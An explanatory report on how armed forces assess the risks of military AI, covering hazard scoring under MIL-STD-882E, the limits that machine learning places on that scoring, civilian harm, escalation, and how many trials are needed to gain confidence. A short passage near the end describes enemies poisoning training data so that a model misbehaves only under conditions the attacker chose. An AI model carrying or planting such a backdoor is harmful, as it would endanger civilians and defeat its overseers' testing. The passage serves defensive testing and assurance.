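# Risk assessment for military AI adopted without international agreement

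## What risk assessment means in a weapons programme

Risk assessment for a weapon means finding out how it could cause unintended harm, estimating how bad and how likely that harm would be, and deciding whether to field the weapon anyway. Armed forces did this for aircraft and missiles long before machine learning. They now have to do it for software that recognises targets, proposes them to a commander, or helps to run the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. States have no binding agreement on how to assess these uses, and each follows its own rules.

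Public information about those rules comes mostly from the United States and its allies, which publish a good deal of their procedure but very few of their findings about particular weapons. China and Russia publish less of both. A state can assess a weapon thoroughly and keep the results secret, so this gap does not prove that Chinese or Russian engineers skip the work.

### Automation, AI and autonomy

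Automation means having a machine perform a task by following set rules, with or without machine learning. Military AI is software, usually built by machine learning, that armed forces use for tasks from maintenance to targeting. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense has used nearly the same definition since 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists reported on its first directive on the subject.

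Autonomy describes what people have left a machine to do by itself, whatever technology it uses, so a weapon can be autonomous without AI. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace autonomous weapons back to the torpedoes of the Second World War that steered themselves by sound after launch. Dozens of navies have for years relied on automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. AI can also be used outside weapons, and a program that predicts when a truck engine will fail may be sophisticated AI. Autonomous weapons that use AI are the awkward case for an assessor. Engineers can check a ship's gun against the written criteria it follows, such as the speed and heading of an incoming object, but they have no such list for a classifier that has learned from thousands of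 photographs what a tank looks like.

### The weapon, the adviser and nuclear command

Weapons modernisation means replacing or upgrading existing weapons and the systems used to command them. AI is most visible in the weapon itself. An imaginary example is a loitering munition, a small winged drone with a warhead. An operator draws a search area on a map and launches it. For up to forty minutes, the munition circles, films the ground and scores each vehicle in view by how closely it resembles an armoured one. When a score passes a set threshold, the munition dives. The operator can call off an attack by radio unless hills or jamming cut the link.

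This example munition is an autonomous weapon, though many people would call it "operator-supervised" while the link is working, and it would count as "semi-autonomous" if the operator had to pick each vehicle. One airframe could operate in all three modes in the same afternoon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely conflate these labels, and that the confusion can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. The labels help determine which reviews a weapon must pass under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter.

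A decision-support system proposes targets, assessments or options, which a person then approves or rejects. The US military's Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to recognise objects in surveillance data, and NATO now also uses its successor, the Maven Smart System. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel to help find targets. Because a person decides whether to act on the software's output, a risk assessment has to cover the person and the software together. An attentive officer may catch the software's occasional errors, but a tired one may approve them, with lethal results. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under that approach, assessors would scrutinise the software that nominates a target as well as the missile that hits it.

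The remaining entry point is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Planners discussed AI for this role during the Cold War. The current American debate is about which uses to forbid. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would forbid using AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

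### Hazard, risk and acceptance

The working vocabulary comes from system safety, a branch of engineering whose main American text is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). The standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a "mishap", an unplanned event that results in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Suppose the example munition's classifier gives high scores to a certain type of flatbed lorry when the sun is low. That tendency is the hazard, and a strike on a lorry would be the mishap. The low sun and a shortage of such lorries in the training pictures would be causal factors.

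Severity is the size of the possible harm, and probability is how likely the mishap is. Risk combines the two, and assessors rate it from low to high. Engineers then try to remove the hazard or, failing that, to make the mishap less likely or less harmful. They might retrain the classifier, raise the threshold or forbid launches near dusk. The risk that remains is called residual risk. Risk acceptance is a named official's formal decision to field the system despite that risk.

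No numerical threshold determines when risk is acceptable. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This makes a named person responsible for the decision and requires someone to present the residual risk to that person. But the definition leaves out the people who will be exposed to the risk. The superseded 2000 edition, *MIL-STD-882D*, was more explicit about this, and left the system's "user or customer" to define the acceptable level. The customer's own crews bear most of the danger from a transport aircraft, but much of the danger from the example munition falls on lorry drivers in another country.

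The standard's definitions also exclude some harms. A mishap is unintentional by definition, so the risk calculation leaves out the death of a tank crew in an attack that goes to plan. The standard's list of harms does not include the escalation of a crisis. If the munition strays over a border and destroys an army truck, an assessor can record the driver's death and the loss of the truck, but not the retaliation that might follow.

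### From requirement to fielding

A briefing from the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, sets out the safety process in eight steps: document the approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk, choose measures to reduce it, apply them, verify that they worked, accept the remaining risk, and manage it for the rest of the weapon's life. In practice, the steps take years and run alongside work by testers and lawyers.

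Risk assessment in a weapons programme starts with the military requirement. If an army wants a weapon that can stop armoured columns at night and under heavy jamming, much of the risk is fixed before anyone writes code, because jamming will cut the link an operator would use to call off a bad attack. At this stage, safety engineers should draw up a preliminary list of hazards and write design requirements to address the worst of them, such as a timer that disarms the warhead after forty minutes.

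During development, engineers analyse the parts of a munition, such as the classifier, fuse and radio, and then the whole munition. They should also analyse the larger set of systems it works with, which safety engineers call a system of systems. If a decision-support system supplies the wrong search area, a munition that works perfectly may look for targets in a village. A separate analysis covers operation and support, including how crews use the weapon. Crews may set too large a search area, launch in weather in which the weapon wasn't tested, or trust the classifier's score too much.

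Test and evaluation should confirm or correct all of these estimates through trials and analysis that show what a system does and how often it fails. Developers test first, to find faults. Operational testers then have ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions resembling combat. The Senate's draft rules would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that autonomous systems work against enemies who adapt, while the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Before a weapon is fielded, lawyers must also judge whether a commander could use it lawfully, as treaty law requires of many states.

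Someone then signs off on the risk. American engineers use the term "event risk" for the risk of a hazard in one specified configuration of hardware and software during one event, such as a test or fielding. Specifying the configuration is a formality for a missile with fixed electronics, but it matters for the example munition because a retrained classifier is a new configuration, which on a strict reading the old signature does not cover. Assessment should therefore continue during use, with failures and near misses reported to the engineers. The Senate draft would create a central repository for such reports.

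No fixed step in this sequence covers escalation between states. If officials assess it, they do so in war games or staff planning, and the engineers who know how the munition fails may never see the results.

The sequence is also less binding than it looks. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for American procurement staff to the standard as amended in September 2023, says that system safety must cover hazards from AI and autonomy. But when a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. The detailed analyses described above are separate tasks, and the programme's managers decide whether to write them into the contract.

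### How far adoption has gone

Estimates of world spending on military AI are rough. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites a doubling from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028. Maas and colleagues cite $6.3 billion for 2020, more than the 2022 figure, probably because the estimators counted different things. The figures show little more than the order of magnitude and direction of spending.

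On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command, and Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will pair troops with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation and move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Such cycles may well produce better drones, but they also quickly produce new configurations, and somebody needs to assess each one.

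As of early December 2026 the command was still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team's leaders issued a memo on 30 November committing the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo the secretary could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October. The other milestones Vincent lists concern career fields and legal powers, not testing or risk acceptance, though a one-page memo would be unlikely to cover either.

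The nuclear programme is far larger. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the cost of operating and modernising American nuclear forces at $946 billion over the decade, including $79 billion to modernise command, control, communications and early warning. The total is 25 percent above the estimate of two years earlier, and the Reuters reporter Landay notes that it leaves out an 81 percent cost overrun on the new Sentinel missile. The United States is about to replace much of its command machinery and will have to make many decisions about automation as it does so, though none of these sums is a budget for AI. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for defence, with extra money for areas including drones and strategic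 forces.

In 2020, China officially added "intelligentization", its word for the military adoption of AI and related technology, to its modernisation drive, with 2035 as the target year. Its policy of military-civil fusion ties commercial AI firms to the armed forces. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the company DeepSeek to generate combat simulations.

The public record is thinner for Russia. Maas and colleagues count Russia among the leading investors in military AI, and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review alleged that it was building a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo. A 2026 allegation that a fully autonomous Russian weapon killed three people in Ukraine remains unproven.

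Ukraine has used software from the American company Palantir to merge commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped it strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has confirmed this claim, and other reporting from 2026 describes people as still in control of Ukrainian drone operations.

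### Adoption without negotiation

All these states are adopting military AI without having negotiated how to assess its risks. Each sets its own standard, applies it in secret and has no obligation to report the results to other states. International talks continue but have not yet produced binding rules. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The United States, Britain and India have each published similar principles for military AI. China has no formal list, though it endorsed safety and human control in general terms in a 2022 paper to the United Nations. The Belfer Center's paper doubts that the similarity is more than superficial, because governments that agree on a word such as "reliability" can put it into practice quite differently. Some may hardly put their principles into practice at all. Maas and colleagues found in 2023 that many militaries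 still had no clear safety or ethics standards for procuring AI.

International humanitarian law, which limits how war is fought and protects civilians, applies to an attack whatever technology carries it out. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, and take precautions beforehand. A state that sends the example munition into a town full of flatbed lorries cannot defend itself by saying that the software chose the target. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that some states think existing law is sufficient while others want new rules. It advises governments to repeat the risk assessment at every stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

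Existing law governs what a state may do with the munition, but it sets no maximum error rate for the classifier, requires no minimum number of trials, and gives a neighbouring country no right to see the test results. The American safety standard of 2000 allowed for such outside limits by requiring risk to comply with domestic law and with "treaties, and agreements". States have not yet agreed on any such limits for the specific dangers of military AI.

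## Scoring hazards, and why machine learning strains the method

American weapons programmes score hazards by the method in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense standard for system safety. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. Air Force staff were still using 882E in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) set out local safety rules.

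### From hazard to signature

Assessors begin by listing the hazards that could arise from the hardware, the software, the operator controls and the conditions in which troops will use the weapon. They record each hazard in a tracking system that stays open for the weapon's whole life, and assign it a severity category and a probability level.

The most severe of the four categories, catastrophic, covers any death, a permanent total disability, significant and irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical starts at a permanent partial disability, the hospitalization of three people, or a loss of $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that make someone miss a day of work and losses of at least $100,000, and negligible covers anything less severe.

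Probability levels run from frequent down to improbable, with a further level, eliminated, for hazards that the design no longer contains. Under the standard, numbers are preferable where they exist, but programmes that lack data may rely on verbal descriptions such as "will occur several times". The example numerical bands in an appendix are only guidance, and a programme must record whatever numerical definitions it uses. The table below gives the bands and the risk level for each combination of probability and severity.

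| Probability | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 0.01 to below 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.001 to below 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.000001 to below 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

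Engineers then try to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks their options by effectiveness. The best option is to design out the hazard, and the next best is to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe. Engineered safety features, such as the timer that disarms the example munition after forty minutes, rank third, and warning devices rank fourth. Procedures and training rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could kill or permanently disable someone. An order not to launch near dusk, when the munition's classifier confuses lorries with armoured vehicles, is one such procedure.

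The risk level determines who may accept the remaining risk. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the acquisition executive, the top procurement official of a service such as the Army, must sign for a High risk. A programme executive officer, one level down, can accept a Serious risk. The programme manager, who is also responsible for the programme's cost and schedule, can accept a Medium or Low one. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

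### Scoring a strike on a lorry

Suppose trials of the example munition suggest that one attack in every 1,000 hits a civilian vehicle. The driver would probably die, so the severity is catastrophic. A probability of 0.001 per attack is the lower limit of the occasional band, so the matrix rating is High.

If engineers raise the classifier's threshold slightly and the estimate drops to 0.0009, the probability becomes remote and the risk Serious, so a less senior official can sign for it. Telling 0.001 from 0.0009 would take far more trials than most programmes could run, so the change in who signs may be due to statistical noise. The risk then stays Serious until the rate falls below one in a million, when it becomes Medium. It can't be scored Low because a hazard that could kill must be eliminated to score below Medium.

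The score also depends on what the programme counts. The appendix allows the probability to be measured per missile firing, flight hour, year of service or some other unit of exposure. If the munition scores fifty vehicles on each flight, its error rate per vehicle scored is 0.00002, well within the "remote" range. An honest engineer could defend measuring the rate per flight or per vehicle. A reviewer with access to the file could see which one the programme chose, but outsiders usually can't.

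The choice matters more as the number of attacks grows. If each of *n* attacks has the same independent probability *p* of hitting a civilian vehicle, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*, and the expected number of mistakes is *n* times *p*. With *p* at 0.001, a hundred attacks carry a 9.5 percent chance of at least one mistake, and a thousand carry a 63 percent chance. Over 10,000 attacks, the chance is 99.995 percent, and the army should expect to hit about ten civilian vehicles.

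The standard partly addresses this by describing each probability level for a whole fleet as well as for a single item, and its appendix advises programmes to state the size of the fleet. But the verbal descriptions and numerical bands can put the same rate at different levels. At a rate of 0.0009 per attack, 10,000 attacks would still hit about nine civilian vehicles. That fits the fleet description "will occur several times", which belongs to the occasional level, but the numerical band makes the rate remote. An assessor would send the decision to the acquisition executive only if they used the verbal description.

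Ten mistakes in 10,000 attacks might still be fewer than human gunners would make against the same targets. The matrix doesn't include this comparison because it rates the weapon by itself. An official deciding whether to field the munition would need to know what the army would otherwise use, and how often that kills the wrong people.

### Software that advises and software that acts

All of this assumes that someone knows *p*. According to the Department of Defense, the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine at best, and engineers can't derive it from historical data. Most software is written for one application, whereas a hydraulic pump resembles thousands of earlier pumps. The standard therefore has engineers judge how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. Those two judgments set the "level of rigor", which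 is how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the software.

The table shows the five control categories and the analysis each requires when the worst outcome is a death. Everything in the first four rows also needs in-depth safety testing.

| Control category | What the software does | What engineers must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
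| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | Requirements and architecture |
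| 5. No safety impact | None of the above | Nothing further |

The example munition is plainly in category 1 when hills or jamming cut its radio link. A decision-support system might instead propose the same vehicles as targets to an officer who approves 99 of every 100 proposals. Its errors would be acted on almost as often as the munition's. If the officer catches one bad proposal in ten, an error rate of 0.001 falls only to 0.0009.

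Assessors could reasonably disagree about which category the advisory system belongs in. Category 3 explicitly includes software that informs critical decisions, and it allows the programme to skip code analysis. A lenient assessor might choose category 4 and skip design analysis too. On a strict reading that would be a mistake, because category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and the standard reserves that term for harms well short of death. However, the table that sets the level of rigour includes an entry for category 4 software that could cause a catastrophe, which makes the strict reading less clear.

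A strict assessor could also object to placing the advisory system in category 3, which requires several independent safeguards against each hazardous condition. An officer who sees only the software's picture and score, and trusts them out of habit, is hardly an independent safeguard. The assessor would then put the advisory system in the same category as the autonomous munition. However, the categories do not require the assessor to measure how often officers overrule the software.

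Advisory software can receive less scrutiny than autonomous software even when people almost always follow its advice, though how much less depends on the assessor. Losing the code analysis may not matter much for machine learning, because the code that runs a neural network can be short and generic, and the network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers that no engineer can review line by line.

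The difference in who signs to accept the risk may matter more. If a programme omits the required analysis for autonomous software that could kill, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. For the same omission in category 4, it records Medium, and the programme manager can either pay for the analysis or personally accept the risk of omitting it.

Under the example criteria in another appendix, a software defect is rated High if no independent interlock stands between it and a fatal mishap, and Serious if one interlock "or human action" remains. An officer who approves nearly everything therefore lowers the rating as much as a mechanical lock does.

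### Where machine learning breaks the method

Safety officials know that the method needs work. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, concludes that current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. The command had begun revising its rules for classifying software. By October 2024 a joint working group had found 62 gaps in 882E, according to a Department of Defense briefing that set out plans for two further editions, 882F and 882G, if senior officials approved. Mutuel lists AI and civilian harm among the subjects for 882F.

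The first difficulty is that a learned classifier has no single failure rate. Suppose the munition mistakes lorries for armoured vehicles in one attack out of ten when the sun is low, and never at other times. If 1 percent of attacks happen in low sun, the overall rate is 0.001. If the army uses the same munition in a northern winter, where 10 percent of attacks happen in low sun, the rate rises to 0.01 without any change to the software. An enemy can raise it further by hiding tanks among lorries at dusk.

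Errors of this kind also cluster, because every munition carries the same classifier. The formula for the probability of at least one mistake assumes that errors are independent across attacks. If an army makes 10,000 attacks and the 100 made in low sun all fall on one evening, it should expect to hit about ten lorries by mistake that evening. With independent errors at a rate of 0.001, 100 attacks would almost never produce ten mistakes. The expected total over the campaign is ten in both cases, but ten lorries hit in one district on one night may look like a deliberate massacre.

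An extreme version shows how little the score reflects this. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that the software contains a flaw that would make every munition attack the wrong vehicle. The chance of any mistake in 10,000 attacks is now only 0.1 percent, but if the flaw is present, all 10,000 attacks will hit the wrong vehicle. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, and the rate per attack still gives a High risk in the matrix. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, gives a related warning that one malfunction can set off a chain of unintended attacks.

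Even a carefully measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the trials. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas the limits of an AI model's competence are hard to find in advance. A vision system trained mostly on desert images may struggle in jungle. The standard calls for "representative" data where a programme has them, but before a war nobody can be sure what would be representative. If neither the training pictures nor the trials include flatbed lorries of the local make, the estimated error rate will look excellent even if the system misidentifies those lorries.

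Retraining the classifier to recognise lorries may make it worse at recognising tractors, and engineers won't know until they test for it. It is also hard to get an official to accept each new or increased risk when updates arrive weekly, and official policy favours speed. The Department of War's *DoWI 8430.01* (2026), in force since 8 September, promotes reusing software to deliver capabilities faster. But a program that was harmless in one weapon may have much more control in another. The 2012 standard advises engineers to reclassify older software when they connect it to a larger group of systems.

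Part of the trouble is that the munition can do something dangerous without any component failing. When the classifier gives a lorry a high score, the camera works, the program runs as written, and the warhead goes off on command. Mutuel recommends adding system-theoretic process analysis, a technique for finding commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation even if every part works. The danger can come from giving a command, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or letting it last too long or stop too soon. For example, the operator's order to call off an attack might never arrive, or might arrive after the munition has begun its dive.

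The Army tried the technique on its planned family of new aircraft and drones and found missing connections between systems that engineers needed to address. The technique also produces test cases, and Mutuel's version lists noncombatants among the people whose losses count. But the briefing calls such methods an incomplete solution. They can identify hitting a lorry as a hazard, but somebody still has to estimate how often the munition will do so.

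### Foreign civilians and escalation

The standard's definition of a mishap does not mention nationality, so it covers a foreign lorry driver killed by mistake. The standard also requires assessors to consider effects on "the public", without mentioning borders.

The 2023 amendment added explicit language on civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that programmes must now identify civilian-harm requirements and pass them on to subcontractors. The policy behind the change called for features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. The example munition has this feature, but it works only while the radio link holds.

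The amendment's definition of civilian harm is wider in one respect than the definition of a mishap. If a commander orders a strike on a tank, expecting that two people in a nearby house may die, their deaths are arguably not a mishap. They are still civilian harm, because that definition depends on who is harmed, not on whether the attack went wrong. DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that Pentagon policy also considered damage to services such as water and electricity "to the extent practicable". Neither their summary nor Hales's lists any change to the definition of a mishap, so the amendment appears to have made civilian harm a design requirement without adding it to the scoring.

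Neither definition includes escalation, and adding it would not be enough, because the catastrophic category starts at one death and has no upper limit. A single driver's death and the outbreak of a border war would both fall into it. If they were equally probable, they would get the same risk level and need approval at the same level. Nuclear weapon designers have their own numerical limits to meet, but there is no separate category for a conventional munition that might start a war.

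### Two proposed repairs

Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose an AI Readiness Framework to address a weakness in the Pentagon's scale of technology readiness levels. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. A model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The framework would keep staged milestones and add five tests, each with a minimum standard.

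The first test, alignment, is whether the system's behaviour stays within the commander's intent and the rules of engagement. The second, justified confidence, is evidence from trials that the system works reliably enough for its mission, including under stress and alongside human operators. Governance covers control of software versions, independent audits, a way to shut the system down, and monitoring after fielding. Data readiness concerns whether the training and test data suit the mission, and human readiness concerns the operators' training, trust and procedures.

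For the example munition, the data test should show that the training pictures lack local lorries, and governance should catch a retrained classifier before troops load it. This would be a real improvement on a single probability. The framework helps much less in deciding how reliable a system must be. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that alignment is partly a value judgment. For a hypothetical system with a 5 percent error rate, they leave decision-makers to judge whether the mission justifies the risk. A munition could therefore pass all five tests even though decision-makers expect it to hit ten lorries in 10,000 attacks.

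Blanchard and colleagues address the missing threshold by adapting a method from the UN's climate science panel. The method divides risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures available in response. The example munition's classifier is a hazard, and the number of lorries in the search area is exposure. Drivers who cannot leave the area, or do not know that the weapon is there, are more vulnerable. The radio link and the forty-minute timer are part of the response. The method shows that the same munition poses a different risk over an empty plain than over a market road.

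Blanchard and colleagues would also have assessors judge the strength of the evidence behind each probability. This suits machine learning well because assessors could say openly that an estimate of 0.001 from a few hundred trials in one desert deserves less trust than the same estimate from trials in several climates. The results would go into a risk matrix with tolerance thresholds, which regulators could use to prohibit a weapon, permit it under conditions or accept it broadly.

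The thresholds depend on what Blanchard and colleagues call risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will take in pursuit of its aims, so someone has to decide which community's appetite to use. The American standard gives the troops a representative but not the lorry driver. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many stakeholders to decide, but they admit that defining a global community for this purpose is harder than defining a domestic one. An army that fires munitions into another country can't claim to act for the people who live there, whereas a national regulator of chemical plants can at least claim to act for the people who live near the plants.

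The threshold the forum sets would depend largely on who joins it. An army that expects to launch these munitions at an invader may accept hitting ten lorries in 10,000 attacks to stop the tanks, while the government of a country where others fight their wars might accept none. Averaging the two would produce a threshold that neither side had agreed to. If each state set its own, the state that launches the weapon would still decide how much risk other people should bear, as it does now.

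## Testing and how much evidence an assessment needs

Test and evaluation provides the evidence of how many mistakes a weapon makes, which is needed no matter who decides how many are acceptable. A single trial can show that a weapon fails, but it takes a great many trials to show that it rarely fails.

### From stored pictures to the battlefield

Testing usually begins in the laboratory, where engineers show the example munition's classifier thousands of pictures whose contents they know and count its mistakes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on training data, tune it on validation data, and check the finished model on test data that they share with the government's testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves so that developers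 can't tune the model to it. This set shares no examples with the others and includes conditions new to the model.

Laboratory scores are easy to misread. Accuracy is the share of all pictures that a classifier gets right. If one vehicle in 100 is armoured, a classifier that calls everything a lorry is 99 percent accurate but never detects an armoured vehicle. Precision, the share of vehicles flagged as armoured that are armoured, is more useful to an assessor, but it depends on how common armoured vehicles are. If a classifier flags 99 percent of armoured vehicles and 0.1 percent of lorries, about one flagged vehicle in 1,000 is a lorry in a test set with equal numbers of each. On a road with 100 lorries for every armoured vehicle, about one flagged vehicle in eleven is a lorry.

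Simulation lets engineers test the software in situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Field trials add real cameras, weather and radio links. Operational testers record whether the troops using the weapon can predict what it will do and react in time when it does something unexpected. Testing continues through monitoring after the weapon is fielded.

Engineers can also find faults by analyzing a system before it flies. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that applied system-theoretic process analysis, the technique the Army tried on its planned aircraft, to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Starting after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Engineers still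 need trials to estimate how often a fault will occur.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army wants evidence that the munition attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 attacks. Each trial is a mock attack on a test range where the testers know what every vehicle is. If the trials are independent and the probability of a mistake in each is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1−*p*)^*n*.

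The testers want *n* to be large enough that a munition with an unacceptable error rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. They therefore solve:

(1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1−*p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1−*p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. The table also shows how long the trials would take at twenty a day.

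| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without a mistake | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 410 years |

No army could show through live trials alone that the munition meets the one-in-a-million limit for a Medium risk. A more typical programme might complete 300 trials without an error, which would rule out error rates of 1 percent or more. The munition could still hit nearly 100 lorries in 10,000 attacks.

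The 95 percent confidence means that a munition that makes one mistake in 1,000 attacks would fail the test 19 times out of 20. It does not mean that the munition has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that chance would also depend on what engineers knew about it beforehand.

A munition with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, will still fail the test about 78 percent of the time by making at least one mistake in 2,995 trials. Testers could allow one mistake, but they would then need about 4,700 trials for the same confidence. A team behind schedule may prefer to adjust the software and start again. If the adjustments don't change the error rate, a munition right at the limit has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An assessor therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

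### Trials that do not resemble the war

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the attacks the army will make. Suppose again that the munition errs in one attack out of ten in low sun, and never at other times. Testers could run 3,000 trials at midday without a mistake and learn nothing about how it performs in low sun. If they thought to test in low sun, 29 trials would give them a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault.

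The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions among such conditions, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. One response is combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the interactions between conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen trials can include every combination of any two conditions. This is an efficient way to look for faults, but it can't supply an error rate, because trials chosen for variety are not a random sample of the attacks in a war.

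An update can also make the old trials irrelevant, because the 2,995 clean trials describe only one version of the classifier. Unless engineers can show that retraining left the relevant behaviour unchanged, testers have to start counting again from zero. If engineers update the munition's classifier every week and testers run twenty trials a day, each version gets 140 trials. Even if all 140 succeed, they only rule out error rates above about 2 percent. Engineers can rerun the stored pictures on each version much faster, which catches some of the errors an update introduces, but only on the kinds of picture they have stored.

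A system that keeps learning in the field can change between missions, so test results describe it only as it was when tested. The guidebook's example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Avoiding them may help in a forest but not in a desert, and the operators may barely notice the change. For aircraft safety, Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that early machine-learning models stay fixed after training.

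### Interference by enemies and suppliers

A classifier may fail by chance when the sun is low, but an enemy who learns that it fails at dusk will choose to move then. Because the enemy can raise the error rate in combat, random trials cannot put an upper limit on it. Testers need people to play the enemy and search for failures. If such a team finds none, the assessor still cannot rule out that another team, or the same team with more time, would find some.

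The simplest interference is a decoy, which makes the army waste munitions and endangers civilians if the enemy places it near homes. An enemy can also alter what a sensor or program receives, so that the software misreads a scene a person would read correctly. Poisoning happens earlier, when someone corrupts the data a model learns from. A poisoned model may behave normally except in circumstances the attacker has chosen, and 3,000 ordinary trials could easily include none of them. Records of where the data came from, and limits on who can change it, may be better protection than more trials.

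The Department of Defense's manual requires teams testing survivability and lethality to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive or probe the model in their tests. For robots and autonomous systems bought from the civilian market, the British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires programmes to identify how military conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, test for any loss of performance, and pay particular attention to hostile action.

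Even without meaning any harm, a supplier could change which lorries the munition attacks by retraining the model for all its customers or compressing it to run on a cheaper chip. Under the American manual, testers consider the effects of compression and work with programme managers on contracts that give testers access to the models and training data. An army that holds the model's files can check that they are the ones it tested, but one that uses the model through the supplier's service depends on the supplier to report changes.

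Outside researchers often find faults in public models, but they cannot examine military ones. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) points out that companies will probably never release the models they adapt for classified work. The government's own testers may therefore be the only people outside the company who examine these models.

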